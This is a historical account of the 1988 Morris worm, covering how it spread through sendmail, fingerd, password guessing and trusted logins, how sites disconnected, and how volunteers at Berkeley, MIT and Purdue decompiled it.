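# The volunteer response to the 1988 Morris worm and the founding of CERT/CC

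## The Internet in November 1988 and how the worm spread

The Morris worm was a self-copying program that a graduate student released onto the Internet on the evening of Wednesday, 2 November 1988. Overnight it spread to at least a thousand computers, perhaps several thousand, at universities, government laboratories and companies, mostly in the United States. It made many of them too slow to use. No organization was responsible for stopping it, so programmers at the University of California at Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Purdue University and other sites volunteered. They analyzed the program and wrote repairs, and by Friday evening most sites were clear of it. Within weeks the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, set up a standing Computer Emergency Response Team to handle future events of this kind. The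 team's coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University became known as CERT/CC.

### A network with nobody in charge

The Internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that DARPA opened in 1969 to test packet switching, which splits messages into small pieces that travel separately and are reassembled at their destination. In the 1970s DARPA funded a common set of rules, the Internet protocols, so that separate networks could exchange traffic. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to its own network, MILNET, which was unclassified like the ARPANET and stayed connected to it. The National Science Foundation then linked its six supercomputing centers and helped campuses join.

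The Internet grew very fast after that. It had just over 50 member networks in late 1983 and more than 500 by the end of 1988, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a study of the worm by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The number of hosts, or computers attached to the network, grew from about 200 in 1982 to about 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 by early 1989. Perhaps half a million people used them, most commonly for electronic mail.

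No single organization ran the Internet. Five federal agencies paid for research networks, and universities, states and companies paid for others, but each network had its own operations center and was responsible only for its own part. A DARPA official told GAO that this loose structure had given the Internet the flexibility to keep growing. In the fall of 1987, the five agencies had formed an informal coordinating committee, which worked mainly on sharing costs and planning a faster network. Each site was responsible for the security of its own machines.

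The person responsible for a site's computers was often a researcher who looked after them part-time. System management took time away from research, and users told GAO that managers' skill and motivation varied widely. Some sites did not know who their system managers were. Berkeley alone had over 2,000 hosts. Managers who needed help usually asked other managers by email, through mailing lists that reached hundreds of people at once, or on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups known as "news". Email and the mailing lists depended on the Internet, but Usenet depended on it less. Metzger (1998), who had been at the telephone research company Bellcore, recalled in a mailing-list post on the worm's tenth anniversary that Usenet in 1988 still went mostly over dial-up modems.

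A Berkeley researcher estimated that about three-quarters of the computers on the Internet used some version of the Unix operating system. Berkeley distributed its own version, usually called BSD, and several manufacturers built their products on it, so a mistake in Berkeley's code could appear in machines from several companies. Berkeley generally supplied the source code, the text that programmers write and can change. Most manufacturers supplied only binaries, the machine-readable programs made from source code, so their customers had to wait for the manufacturer to fix problems.

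### The name and the author

Writers in 1988 and 1989 disagreed about whether to call the program a worm or a virus. *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford's technical report from Purdue, gives the definitions that computer scientists generally use. A worm runs on its own and sends complete working copies of itself to other machines. A virus is a fragment of code that attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. The word "worm" comes from the "tapeworms" in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Researchers at Xerox borrowed it for programs that moved around a network doing useful work.

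By these definitions the program of 2 November was a worm, but the newspapers called it a virus, and GAO followed them "in deference to popular use". Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team, argued for "virus" on principle in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. They compared a computer's processes to the cells of a body, and said the program tricked a healthy process into producing a new infectious one, much as a virus does with a cell. Spafford answered that the terms were for computer professionals, and that defending "virus" might take an advanced degree in biology.

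Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, wrote the worm. His father was chief scientist of the National Security Agency's National Computer Security Center. A federal jury convicted Morris in January 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

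### Four ways into a machine

The worm could run on only two types of computer, Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX and Sun Microsystems' Sun-3, and only if they used Berkeley Unix or a derivative. Each copy made a list of other hosts and attacked them one after another, using four ways of getting in. It began with gateways, the machines that connect networks, and then attacked hosts named in files on the computer it had infected.

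One was sendmail, the program that handled electronic mail on most Berkeley Unix machines. Sendmail could pass an incoming message to a program instead of a mailbox, which is how an automatic vacation reply works, but normally only the recipient could arrange this. A debugging option removed that restriction, so a sender could put commands where the address belonged and the receiving machine would run them. Spafford (1989) explains in *The Internet Worm* that testers found the option handy because sendmail was hard to configure, and that manufacturers and administrators often left it on. Eichin and Rochlis report that several people told Berkeley one release came with the option enabled, but the next release did too.

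Fingerd, a much smaller program, answered queries about a machine's users, such as somebody's full name or telephone extension. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each query but didn't check the query's length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra 24 spilled into the adjoining memory, where the computer had stored the location of the instruction to carry out once fingerd finished, and replaced it with the location of instructions hidden in the query. This attack, known as a buffer overflow, worked only on the VAX. Sun's fingerd had the same flaw, but the worm carried no version of the attack for Suns, and the oversized query merely crashed the program. Spafford thought a Sun version would have taken a few hours to write.

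The worm's third way in was to guess passwords. Unix stored every user's password in encrypted form, in a file that anybody on the machine could read. Nobody knew a practical way to reverse the encryption, but intruders could encrypt guesses and compare them with the file as often as they liked without leaving a trace in the security logs. The worm first tried no password at all, the account name, the account name doubled or spelled backwards, and the user's first or last name. Then it tried a list of 432 words it carried, including "algebra", "beethoven" and "wizard", and finally the words in the machine's spelling dictionary.

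Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, calculated that trying the list would take at least nine hours and a typical dictionary about four weeks, so few copies can have got far into the dictionary before somebody killed them. Some sites told Spafford that simple guessing had quickly broken more than half their passwords, so the worm hardly needed the dictionary. The weakness was already known. A 1984 paper from AT&T Bell Laboratories, co-written by Morris's father, reported a survey of more than 100 password files in which the account name and a couple of variations guessed between 8 and 30 percent of the passwords.

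The last way in involved no programming error. Berkeley Unix let a site, or a single user, keep a list of other machines from which people could log in without a password. A Defense Department official told GAO this was like an office building with a guard at the entrance and unlocked doors inside. The worm read these lists and tried to log in to the machines on them. When it guessed someone's password, it also tried that password on the person's accounts on other machines, since many people used one password everywhere.

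The worm could enter a machine in several independent ways, so blocking any one of them gave little protection. A site that had fixed its mail program could still be infected through fingerd or through another machine it trusted.

### Infection in two stages

Whichever entrance it used, the worm sent only a 99-line program through it, which people who studied the worm called the grappling hook. The hook arrived as source code, and the target machine's own compiler turned it into a binary that the machine could run. It then connected back to the machine it had come from, sent a number to identify itself, and collected three files: the main program as a binary for the Sun, the same program as a binary for the VAX, and the hook's own source code for use on the next victim. The attacking worm had the new host try the binaries in turn. If one ran, the new copy of the worm began building its own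 list of targets.

This arrangement kept the hook, which had to pass through the narrow entrance, short and simple. It also let the hook run on machines other than Suns and VAXes. The main program could not start on those machines, but the failed attempts still used up computing time. Spafford notes that the hook had room for 20 files but carried only three, which made people wonder whether Morris had a larger version in mind.

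The worm was designed to be hard to notice once it was running. It used the name of the ordinary Unix command interpreter, which appears in any list of running programs. It read its files into memory and deleted them from the disk. Every few minutes it started a new process and ended the old one, so that no single process seemed to have been running for long. The code included no way for anyone, including Morris, to shut the worm down.

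### Why the machines slowed to a halt

The worm caused trouble because so many copies ran at once. A single copy would have been a light burden, since it spent much of its time asleep. Morris evidently expected the worm to reach the same machine more than once, because he wrote a routine to deal with it. Each new copy looked for an older one on the same host. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would mark itself to quit. If this had worked every time, a host would have ended up with about one copy, however often the worm broke in.

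But one new copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check for other copies, so it could never lose the toss that decided which copy would quit. Spafford supposed that this was a precaution against decoys, because an administrator might otherwise have cleared the machine by writing a fake worm that won every toss.

If a host suffers 70 infection attempts and all of them succeed, on average 10 of the new copies (70 ÷ 7) skip the check and stay for good. If the check works perfectly among the other 60, they eliminate one another until one remains, and the host is left with 11 copies instead of one. Seventy attempts is a plausible number. A computer in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 through fingerd alone between midnight and 7:30 a.m. Had they all succeeded, about 32 copies would have skipped the check.

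The check did not always work. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, none found an older copy to exchange numbers with. They all then tried to become the copy that answered later arrivals. One succeeded, and the rest stopped taking part in the check and ran indefinitely. On a busy machine, the exchange could take too long, and a new copy that got no answer in time continued as if it were alone. The check therefore worked less well as more copies ran on a machine.

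A copy that lost a toss also kept running until it had tried more than ten words from its list against every account. Seeley estimated that this took more than 15 minutes, long enough to attack at least eight other hosts. A new copy received no record of which machines already had the worm, so it was liable to attack the host it had just come from.

The total is higher because copies that lose the check are slow to quit. If the 70 copies arrive one a minute, then after 70 minutes the host is running the 10 that skipped the check, about 13 from the last quarter of an hour that have lost or will lose but have not yet quit, and one survivor, about two dozen in all. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main reason for the overload. That fits a machine left alone all night, where copies that skip the check keep accumulating. In the first hour, slow quitting contributes more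 to the overload. This estimate leaves out copies that slipped through because of bad timing.

Seeley's record of the main computer science machine at the University of Utah, a VAX 8600, shows how quickly the worm could overload a machine. Its load average, the average number of jobs running or waiting to run over the last minute, was normally between 0.5 and 2 in the evening. The worm got in at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time. The load was 5 at 12:21 a.m. and 16 at 1:01. At 1:06, 77 minutes after the infection, the machine reached its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. Jeff Forys, who was looking after it, killed all the worms at 1:20, but by 1:41 new ones had pushed the load to 27.

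This overload exposed the worm early. The worm's network traffic looked ordinary, and computer experts told GAO that with slight changes the program could have gone undetected for weeks while altering files. Eichin and Rochlis considered the faulty check critical to the worm's failure because the overload it caused led people to investigate.

### What it harmed, how far it reached and what it cost

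The worm did not destroy data, alter users' files, read private mail or send passwords back to its author, but Seeley lists many other harms. Some machines crashed under the load. Administrators had to restart others, which threw people off and killed long-running jobs. Mail arrived days late, and some projects missed deadlines. Staff across the country dropped their work to fight the worm around the clock. Managers at one institution were so frightened that they erased every disk that had been in use at the time.

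Most accounts say that the worm infected 6,000 computers. The figure comes from an interview that MIT staff gave to a Boston television crew on the Thursday night. They said that the Internet had 60,000 hosts, a number from a talk at an engineering meeting the month before, and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 hosts. Eichin and Rochlis, who were there, call the 10 percent "a pure guess". Reporters applied that percentage to the whole Internet and got 6,000, which some reported as "at least 6,000".

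There was no good reason to assume that other sites resembled MIT. Staff at the research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines in one center and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. The worm attacked machines at the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in 12 hours, but none was susceptible. A Harvard researcher surveyed users over the Internet and estimated that the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines. Spafford's estimate of less than 5 percent of machines also comes to fewer than 3,000. The lower range deserves more trust because it rests at least partly on asking people, although such a survey misses anyone who did not reply. GAO found no official count, partly because no organization was responsible for making one.

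Estimates of the cost are even less precise. The Harvard researcher put the total loss between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center reported a loss of $72,500 and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory $100,000, most of it in staff time. If those two figures are correct, the bottom of the researcher's range must be too low. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* cites court documents that put the cleanup at between $200 and $53,000 per site. Livermore's figure is nearly twice the top of that range, so the sites were probably not all counting the same things.

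## Warnings and the decision to disconnect

Most of the people who saw the worm on Wednesday night thought it was a local fault. Pascal Chesnais, at MIT's Media Lab, noticed strange processes some time after 10 p.m. and assumed a program had run out of control. He and his colleagues killed the processes and went out for dinner and ice cream. At about 4 a.m. a student at Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, saw an error message about a full system table and ignored it because he had coursework to do. At Purdue, Gene Spafford found the machines so overloaded at 7:30 a.m. that he couldn't read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He blamed a recurring hardware problem and asked for a restart.

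The Defense Communications Agency, which ran MILNET, also failed to recognize the worm as it spread. Its staff told a review meeting held by the National Computer Security Center on 8 November that hosts dropped off the network all the time and that the worm's spread had looked like routine activity. The Center's record of the meeting is part of the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). Nobody telephoned the agency until about 5 a.m. on Thursday, twelve hours after Morris released the worm. Any earlier warning had to come from people whose own machines were in trouble.

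Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley at Berkeley understood what was happening sooner than most. They noticed an unusual load on a gateway there soon after the worm got in at 10:04 p.m. (all times are Eastern). By 11:40 they knew the worm was spreading through sendmail and trusted logins, and they began switching off network services as a precaution.

### The first public warning

Peter Yee, a Berkeley student who also worked under contract for NASA, was helping them. At 2:28 a.m. on Thursday he posted a warning to TCP-IP, a mailing list about the Internet protocols. Yee's *Internet VIRUS alert* (1988) begins, "We are currently under attack from an Internet VIRUS." He named five victims: Berkeley, the University of California at San Diego, Livermore, Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center. He explained that the worm came in by mail and that deleting its files did not help because it would return.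 He could not say what it would eventually do. He gave a Berkeley telephone number and the names of two colleagues who could answer questions.

Yee's only remedy was to turn off the services the worm seemed to use: remote login, file transfer, finger, remote commands and mail. Anyone who followed this advice would stop receiving mail, including any later message on the same list.

Accounts disagree about when Yee wrote. Eichin and Rochlis give 2:28 a.m., which agrees with the archived posting, and Spafford gives 2:38. The National Computer Security Center's staff put it three hours earlier, at 11:28 p.m. on Wednesday. They almost certainly mistook a Pacific time for an Eastern one, since Seeley, who gives every time in Pacific, has 11:28 p.m. Their own chronology also rules out the earlier time, because it puts the attack on Livermore, which Yee listed as a victim, at 1:05 a.m.

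The three hours affect how useful the warning could have been. At 11:28 p.m. the worm had not yet reached Utah's main machine. DARPA staff estimated that it had spread to more than a thousand computers by midnight, while Cliff Stoll, a computer security expert at Harvard, thought it had reached about a thousand by 4 a.m. If the worm infected no more than 3,000 machines in total, DARPA's estimate means that it had reached at least a third of them before Yee sent his warning. By then, most system managers in the eastern half of the country were in bed.

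### Calls between people who knew each other

News often travelled better by telephone. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory (BRL) kept six four-line telephones busy throughout the response. In slides for the review meeting, BRL (1988) listed the people its staff had worked with through the night, including Stoll, Keith Bostic of Berkeley's Computer Systems Research Group, an officer at the Pentagon and staff who monitored MILNET. Bostic spent much of Thursday answering calls from frightened system managers around the country.

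Two graduate students at MIT tried several times to reach Yee before they got through to Lapsley, who told them what Berkeley knew. MIT's central network staff learned much of the story at about 3 p.m. on Thursday, when they called Milo Medin at NASA. Their network had been connected all day, but many of them had not yet seen the messages about the worm. Medin told them to talk to Yee and the Berkeley group.

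Eichin and Rochlis credit this "old boy network" with much of the success. But it depended on knowing the right people and on recognizing them. When the MIT team called Berkeley at 5:45 a.m. on Friday, the person who answered Bostic's phone suspected a trick. The team offered an MIT number from the Internet's official directory so he could call back to check, but he never called. People outside these circles could wait much longer for news. Many administrators first learned of the worm from newspapers or television, according to Spafford. CNN led with it at 10 p.m. on Thursday.

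Stoll alerted the operations centers of MILNET and ARPANET at 5 a.m. Fifteen minutes later, someone at the University of Pittsburgh also told the MILNET monitoring center. At 6:45 Stoll called the National Computer Security Center. A minute later he sent a message, *Virus on the Arpanet* (1988), reporting that he had evidence of more than ten infected sites and suspected well over 50.

Stoll warned his readers that he was tired and that they should not believe everything he wrote. He had the day of the week wrong. More seriously, he thought that most Berkeley Unix and Sun systems did not have the sendmail flaw unless a manager had recompiled the program with debugging on. Many machines came with debugging on, so a manager who trusted Stoll might have left a vulnerable machine unfixed. The message appeared in Neumann's *RISKS DIGEST 7.69* (1988), an electronic newsletter about computer hazards,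 at 6:52 p.m., twelve hours after he wrote it.

Official channels were slow even when somebody used them early. Livermore told Department of Energy headquarters about the worm at 5:30 a.m. Headquarters told Los Alamos, another department laboratory, at 9:00, and at 10:00 it advised the department's seven ARPANET hosts to leave the network. By then Berkeley's first fix had been on the network for four hours. Researchers at Los Alamos complained that most of the information they received was inaccurate, partly because it passed from one nontechnical person to another.

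According to GAO (1989), the Defense Communications Agency reported that users did not know whom to tell about the worm or how to report it. There was no plan for such an emergency. Eichin and Rochlis ask how many people could have found the phone number of Ohio State University's network manager at 3 a.m., and whether it would have been up to date.

### The phage list

After the restart at Purdue, Spafford read Bostic's message about the worm. A little after 8 a.m. he forwarded it to a Usenet newsgroup for important announcements, to a mailing list of news administrators and to more than 30 other people who ran large sites. Most of those people had not heard about the worm until then. They wrote to one another all day about what the worm was doing, and the group became a mailing list called phage, which Spafford ran from Purdue. It eventually had more than 300 recipients.

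Eichin and Rochlis say that Spafford created the phage mailing list at 9:20 p.m. on Thursday. Spafford records a message from the University of Rochester reaching the list at 7:37, so it may have existed in some form before 9:20. He sent the list a workaround at 9:20, so the MIT team may have mistaken the first message they received for the start of the list. By Eichin and Rochlis's account, phage opened 28 hours after Morris released the worm.

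The list was valuable because it reached many of the right people quickly despite the outages. The TCP-IP list, where Yee had posted, depended on a computer at SRI. Bostic's colleagues found they could get a message through it quickly only by telephoning Mark Lottor at SRI and asking him to push the mail queue through by hand. Purdue's mail could be slow too. Spafford's morning warning reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m., almost 13 hours after he sent it.

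### Why sites cut themselves off

While these messages were circulating, people at many sites switched off mail or disconnected from the network entirely. They had good reasons, given what they knew early on Thursday.

The worm seemed to arrive by mail. Sendmail was the first route anyone identified, and Yee's posting listed it first. When Chesnais and his colleagues worked out what was happening at the Media Lab, he left a notice for its users saying that the virus spread "via mail of all things". He wrote that the lab would not accept outside mail or send any until somebody found a way to kill the virus and to tell everyone about it without using email.

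Machines that stayed connected were often reinfected after the worm was killed. At Utah, Jeff Forys gave up and shut down the main computer at 1:49 a.m. By 2:21 it was running again with a load of 37, ten higher than before, although he had been killing worms continuously. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center spent part of Thursday morning clearing their machines, but the machines reinfected each other. A computer overloaded by the worm was of little use on the network anyway. The Media Lab's staff were more concerned about losing computing time to the worm than about temporarily losing their connection.

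Nobody knew what else the program might do. It was reasonable to suspect that it was altering files in ways that would be discovered only later, and that every hour spent looking for a cure gave it more time to do so. Disconnecting from the network at least kept new copies from arriving.

Without a plan, people also fell back on what they had done before. In May 1988, rumors of an imminent virus attack had prompted a great deal of defensive work before they turned out to be a hoax. DARPA's staff based many of their procedures in November on that experience. They disabled their network connections during the night, switched off machines on Thursday morning and restored everything within 18 hours of the worm's arrival there.

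### Who disconnected, and for how long

The table gives the best-documented cases. The times come from Eichin and Rochlis and from the review meeting's chronology in the Department of Defense file, except the time of BRL's return, which comes from BRL.

| Site | What it cut | From | Until | Time off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Media Lab | Gateway to the campus network | 11:40 p.m. Wednesday | By 3:00 a.m. Thursday | Up to 3 hours 20 minutes |
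| MIT Media Lab, again | The whole building | 11:30 a.m. Thursday | 2:30 p.m. Friday | 27 hours |
| Livermore | Connections to outside networks | 4:48 a.m. Thursday | Noon Friday | 31 hours |
| BRL | Connection to MILNET | 10:00 a.m. Thursday | Noon Tuesday (planned) | 5 days |
| MIT mathematics department | Gateway to the campus network | 10:15 a.m. Thursday | 3:15 p.m. Thursday | 5 hours |
| Defense Communications Agency | Mailbridges between MILNET and ARPANET | 11:30 a.m. Thursday | 11:00 a.m. Friday | 23½ hours |

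The Media Lab's gateway was back by 3 a.m. but was still refusing outside mail, according to a notice Chesnais posted ten minutes later. At 11:30 a.m. he asked MIT's network staff to isolate the entire building. The request suggests that refusing mail had not solved the problem, though he may instead have learned more about the worm by then.

Officials at Livermore put together a team of six, which stayed in close touch with Berkeley by telephone. At 4 a.m. they thought the problem serious enough to consider disconnecting, and they disconnected 48 minutes later. Berkeley then told them that it was working on a fix for sendmail. At 6:30 Livermore put the fix on one VAX and reconnected that machine as a test, but the worm got back in. By 3 p.m. the staff had installed later fixes on all the laboratory's computers and restarted its internal networks, but they waited until noon on Friday to reopen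 the outside connections.

BRL was at less risk from the worm than most sites but stayed disconnected longer. An Army regulation required every host to defend its own connection to the network, and the worm attacked only one or two of the laboratory's machines. By noon on Thursday, two hours after disconnecting, the staff had checked their internal network and found no worm. But most of the Army's weapons systems for the year 2000 were being designed there, and the staff preferred to be cautious. At 11 p.m. they connected a single protected machine to MILNET as a trap, and at 12:30 a.m. on Saturday it caught a copy of the worm. They then spent days studying the program and checking their machines before rejoining the network. BRL estimated that it spent 500 hours in total on the response.

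The Defense Communications Agency's decision affected far more people. Its mailbridges carried traffic between the research network and MILNET, the military network, and at 11:30 a.m. on Thursday its staff set them to block everything in both directions. The worm had already reached MILNET by infecting a BRL machine at 11:45 the night before, and Stoll had told the MILNET operations center about it six and a half hours before the agency acted. Closing the bridges could still stop new copies from crossing, but it also cut MILNET sites off from direct contact with Berkeley and MIT, where people were doing much of the work on a cure. BRL gives 6:45 a.m. on Friday as the time the military gateways reopened, more than four hours earlier than the usual account. Both times are probably right, since the agency told the review meeting that it had reopened a connection early that morning at BRL's request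 and restored the rest later.

Other sites were offline for shorter or less certain periods. Boston University cut its external links, and NASA Ames disconnected too. SRI's computer science laboratory took its gateway down for about two hours on Thursday morning. At MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, a graduate student began switching off network equipment at about 8 a.m. This also cut off people whose computers did not run Unix and were in no danger. They complained, and at about 11:15 he and a colleague turned the equipment back on and unplugged the Unix machines instead.

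MIT's central network staff never cut the university's outside connections and, by their own account, loathed the idea. Berkeley stayed connected too, although it had switched off several services on its machines. Staying connected let the two universities exchange messages and code while they studied the worm. It was less dangerous for MIT than for some other places because the worm tended to attack gateways, and MIT's ran the university's own software instead of Unix. MIT also let its departments isolate themselves, and several did.

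### Andy Sudduth's warning

The best-known message disrupted by the disconnections was an anonymous warning from somebody who knew how the worm worked. On Wednesday night, when Morris realized that the worm was spreading much faster than he had planned, he called Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Sudduth posted to the TCP-IP list that there might be a virus loose on the Internet, though he hoped it was a hoax. He told readers to stop running fingerd or fix its buffer overflow, to rebuild sendmail without its debugging option, and to stop running rexecd, a service that lets users run commands on a machine remotely.

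Sudduth sent the message through a mail program at Brown University under an invented address. On Saturday he admitted writing it and said he had not wanted to answer questions about how he knew. Eichin and Rochlis believe that only someone with information from the worm's author could have described the fingerd flaw at that hour, when nobody else had identified it.

The message had to pass through relay.cs.net, a mail relay that its operators had shut down to fight the worm. Most accounts say that it took about 26 hours to reach MIT, a figure that comes from Eichin and Rochlis. They counted 20 hours at the relay and another 6 on the way from SRI. But they also print the message's routing headers, where each machine recorded the time it received the message, and the headers give a different answer:

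- The relay received the message at 3:47 a.m. on Thursday.
- SRI received it at 11:23 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, which is 2:23 a.m. Eastern on Saturday. It had spent about 46½ hours at the relay.
- MIT received it at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, a little more than 3½ hours later.

The message took about 50 hours to arrive, so the figure of 26 hours is a day too short. Seeley and eWeek both say that the relay held the message for about two days, and the MIT team first saw it on Saturday afternoon.

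Bostic posted a patch for fingerd at 10:18 p.m. on Thursday, 18 hours and 44 minutes after Sudduth's warning. Spafford gives the time as 7:19 p.m., which is probably another unconverted Pacific time. The patch had been available for almost 32 hours when Sudduth's message reached MIT.

The lost message was probably less valuable than the interval of nearly 19 hours suggests. Yee had told people to turn off finger an hour before Sudduth did. Repairing fingerd required its source code, so for sites with only binaries the two warnings amounted to the same advice. Sudduth's description of the flaw would have been most useful to the Berkeley group, which posted its first fix, for sendmail, at 5:58 a.m. If his message had arrived promptly and they had believed it, they might have included fingerd in that fix, about 16 hours sooner than they did.

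The Berkeley group might not have acted on the warning, though. At 8:07 a.m. Edward Wang, also at Berkeley, worked out the fingerd attack and mailed an explanation to Karels, who did not see it for about 12 hours. If the group could miss a colleague's explanation, it could easily have missed or doubted one from a stranger with an invented address.

### What disconnecting gained and lost

Eichin and Rochlis describe complete isolation from the network as inconvenient but simple and very effective at stopping the worm, whereas switching off mail was simple but did not stop it. They still conclude that sites that disconnected at the first sign of trouble hurt themselves and everyone else. These sites could not report what they had found or receive fixes promptly, and other sites that relied on them to relay mail lost that service. Spafford likewise reports that attempts to quarantine machines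 slowed the spread of Berkeley's instructions. Researchers at Harvard complained that they could not communicate with sites that had disconnected.

Much of this criticism applies best to sites that cut only mail. These sites lost the easiest way to receive instructions, while the worm could still get in by other routes and copies already inside could keep running. If the site was a mail relay, it also cut off people further along who had no say in the decision. Eichin and Rochlis put the longest delay to a critical message at 20 hours, but according to the headers in their own paper, Sudduth's message waited more than twice as long at one relay. Usenet was another way to get messages, but some sites switched it off too.

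A site that disconnected completely was safe from new infections and could not infect others, although it still had to clear out the copies it already had. The benefit to other sites could be considerable, but Eichin and Rochlis do not count it in favor of disconnecting. For a department that relayed no mail, full isolation probably did more good than harm on Thursday morning, as long as somebody there could get news by telephone.

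Livermore had such a contact in Berkeley. Its staff reconnected only one machine to try the first sendmail fix. They found out before breakfast that the fix was not enough, and they had not put the rest of the laboratory at risk. BRL similarly used telephones and a single trap machine. According to both the DARPA staff and GAO, many other sites left one or two computers running to keep in touch and watch the worm. This seems to have been the best choice for a site that was not a relay, because it kept most machines safe and still let people receive fixes and report what they learned.

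Other sites could have used Livermore's discovery that the sendmail fix alone did not work. Spafford posted a general warning about this only at 2:50 p.m. on Thursday, more than eight hours after Livermore's test, after Purdue found patched machines infected again. He says that people at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, had known this for over 12 hours and had never publicized it. Berkeley and MIT had both stayed on the network, so disconnection cannot explain their silence.

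Staying connected was safest for people who could act on what they received. Bostic's first message included a workaround that would have blocked all the worm's routes, so a manager who received it at 6 a.m. and followed all of it could have protected a machine without leaving the network. But a manager who fixed only sendmail, or who could not tell which of several conflicting fixes to trust, remained exposed to the fingerd attack until Bostic's patch came out 16 hours later. Eichin and Rochlis, who advised staying connected, worked at MIT, which had the source code and plenty of people who could read it. Their advice suits places like that better than a site with a part-time manager and only binaries.

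Some participants objected to closing the network as a defense. Mike Muuss of BRL and Stoll argued that each host should protect itself, since the network had worked perfectly and the flaws were in programs on the hosts. Jeff Schiller, MIT's network manager, compared the Internet to a highway system. He said that anybody can drive up to a house and probably break into it, but nobody concludes that the roads should close. This is a sound argument about how to prevent the next worm, but it was less help on Thursday morning to someone whose machines were already full of copies and who had no working fix. Muuss's own laboratory disconnected even though every host there did defend itself.

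The agency's decision to close the mailbridges is harder to defend. It closed them long after the worm had crossed, and it made the decision for every site that relied on them, including those that wanted to stay in touch. Mail relays that shut down did the same to the sites they served. The people at the review meeting later asked for an emergency channel over telephone lines, so that fixes could still get through if the network went down.

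Reconnecting took some sites much longer than getting rid of the worm. Most machines were back on the Internet by Tuesday 8 November, and traffic was close to normal. But Spafford reports that some sites were still disconnected more than three weeks after the outbreak because their managers doubted their systems were secure. They had some reason for caution, since monitoring equipment kept recording attempted infections until early December.

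On 29 November the links between MILNET and ARPANET went down again. An intruder had broken into a MILNET machine through an old flaw in a file transfer program, and investigators had traced him to a computer on the ARPANET. This time the disconnection was immediate. The Defense Communications Agency called it a test, and confusion and rumors about what had happened spread for the next two days.

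## How Berkeley, MIT and Purdue took the worm apart

By Thursday afternoon people knew several ways to keep the worm out of a machine, but nobody knew what it had done to the machines it had already entered. Eichin and Rochlis say the programmers who studied it wanted to learn how to stop further attacks, whether it had altered or destroyed data, and whether it had left "time bombs", code that would do damage later.

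The hook was easy to read because it travelled as source code. When the worm mailed it to a site whose mail program lacked the flaw, that program returned the message, with the hook's text inside, to the postmaster of the infected site. People collected copies this way, according to the Department of Defense file. But the hook only fetched the main program, which travelled as a binary. To find out what the main program did, somebody had to decompile it into equivalent source code.

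### Catching a copy

The worm deleted its files from the disk once it was running, so capturing a copy took some effort. But Unix keeps a deleted program's contents on the disk, without a name, until the program stops. If somebody restarted a machine while the worm was running, the routine that repairs the disk after a restart would recover the file.

A bug also left copies of the worm's files on overloaded machines. If a target took more than 30 seconds to build the worm, the attacking copy failed to delete the files it had sent. Seeley reports that 86 sets of files, totaling 13 megabytes, piled up on one machine at Utah in five and a half hours.

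At 1:30 p.m. on Thursday, Dan Geer and Jeff Schiller took the worm's VAX and Sun binaries from infected machines at MIT's Statistics Center. Later that day two students, Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o, got a VAX binary and a core dump from a machine at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. A core dump is a file that records a running program's memory. Morris had tried to prevent core dumps by having the worm switch off the usual way of making them, but Seeley notes that there were other ways.

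### Decoding the text

Most programs contain some ordinary text, such as the names of the files they open, and a reader can learn a lot from it before looking at the instructions. Morris had lightly disguised the worm's text by flipping the first and last of the eight bits that store each character. The letter "s", which is 01110011, became 11110010. Flipping the same two bits again restores the letter.

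Zanarotti and Ts'o quickly worked out how the worm's text was disguised and began decoding it by hand. By 9 p.m. Ts'o had written a program to do it, and the team had a list of all the text except the 432 passwords the worm carried. Morris had disguised those differently, by flipping only the first bit of each letter. Ts'o's program would therefore have got the last bit of every letter wrong and turned "beethoven" into "cdduinwdo".

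### Turning the binary back into C

The worm's main program contained about 60,000 bytes of instructions and data. The first step was disassembly, which lists the machine instructions one by one. The MIT team used adb, a disassembler, and a manual for the machine. Programmers at Purdue used another disassembler, unas.

A disassembled program is readable but very verbose. Spafford prints the nine instructions that the worm hid, after some padding, in its query to fingerd. They are equivalent to one line in the programming language C. The first two put the hexadecimal numbers 68732f and 6e69622f into memory. Read as characters from right to left, these are "/sh" and "/bin". The next six prepare a list of arguments, and the last calls the operating system to run /bin/sh, the Unix command interpreter.

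Seeley and his colleagues could tell that Morris had written the main program in C, so they translated it back into C. They could do this because a compiler translates in regular ways. For example, a loop becomes a jump back to an earlier instruction, and an "if" becomes a comparison followed by a jump. Someone who has read a lot of compiled C can recognize these patterns and write C that would produce them. But the compiler discards the programmer's comments, so the reader has to work out what each routine is for.

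Names make a binary easier to understand, and Morris had left some in the worm. Eichin and Rochlis were astonished to find that the main password-guessing routine was still named "cracksome". Seeley thought Morris had removed most of the names. The Berkeley group made up its own for the rest, including "infect" for a routine that attacks other hosts and, "for sentimental reasons", "muck" for the table of accounts.

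Serious decompiling at MIT began after midnight. Zanarotti and Ts'o moved from the student computing group's office to Project Athena's building, bringing the decoded text and much of the main module, which starts the program and calls the other routines. Mark Eichin, who had recently taken apart the programs in some memory chips and had slept until late that afternoon, divided the remaining routines among the team.

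At 1:55 a.m. on Friday, Eichin found the first bug in the worm. A routine that was supposed to clear a block of memory passed along the block itself instead of its location. At 2:04, Zanarotti had a C version of the main module that compiled.

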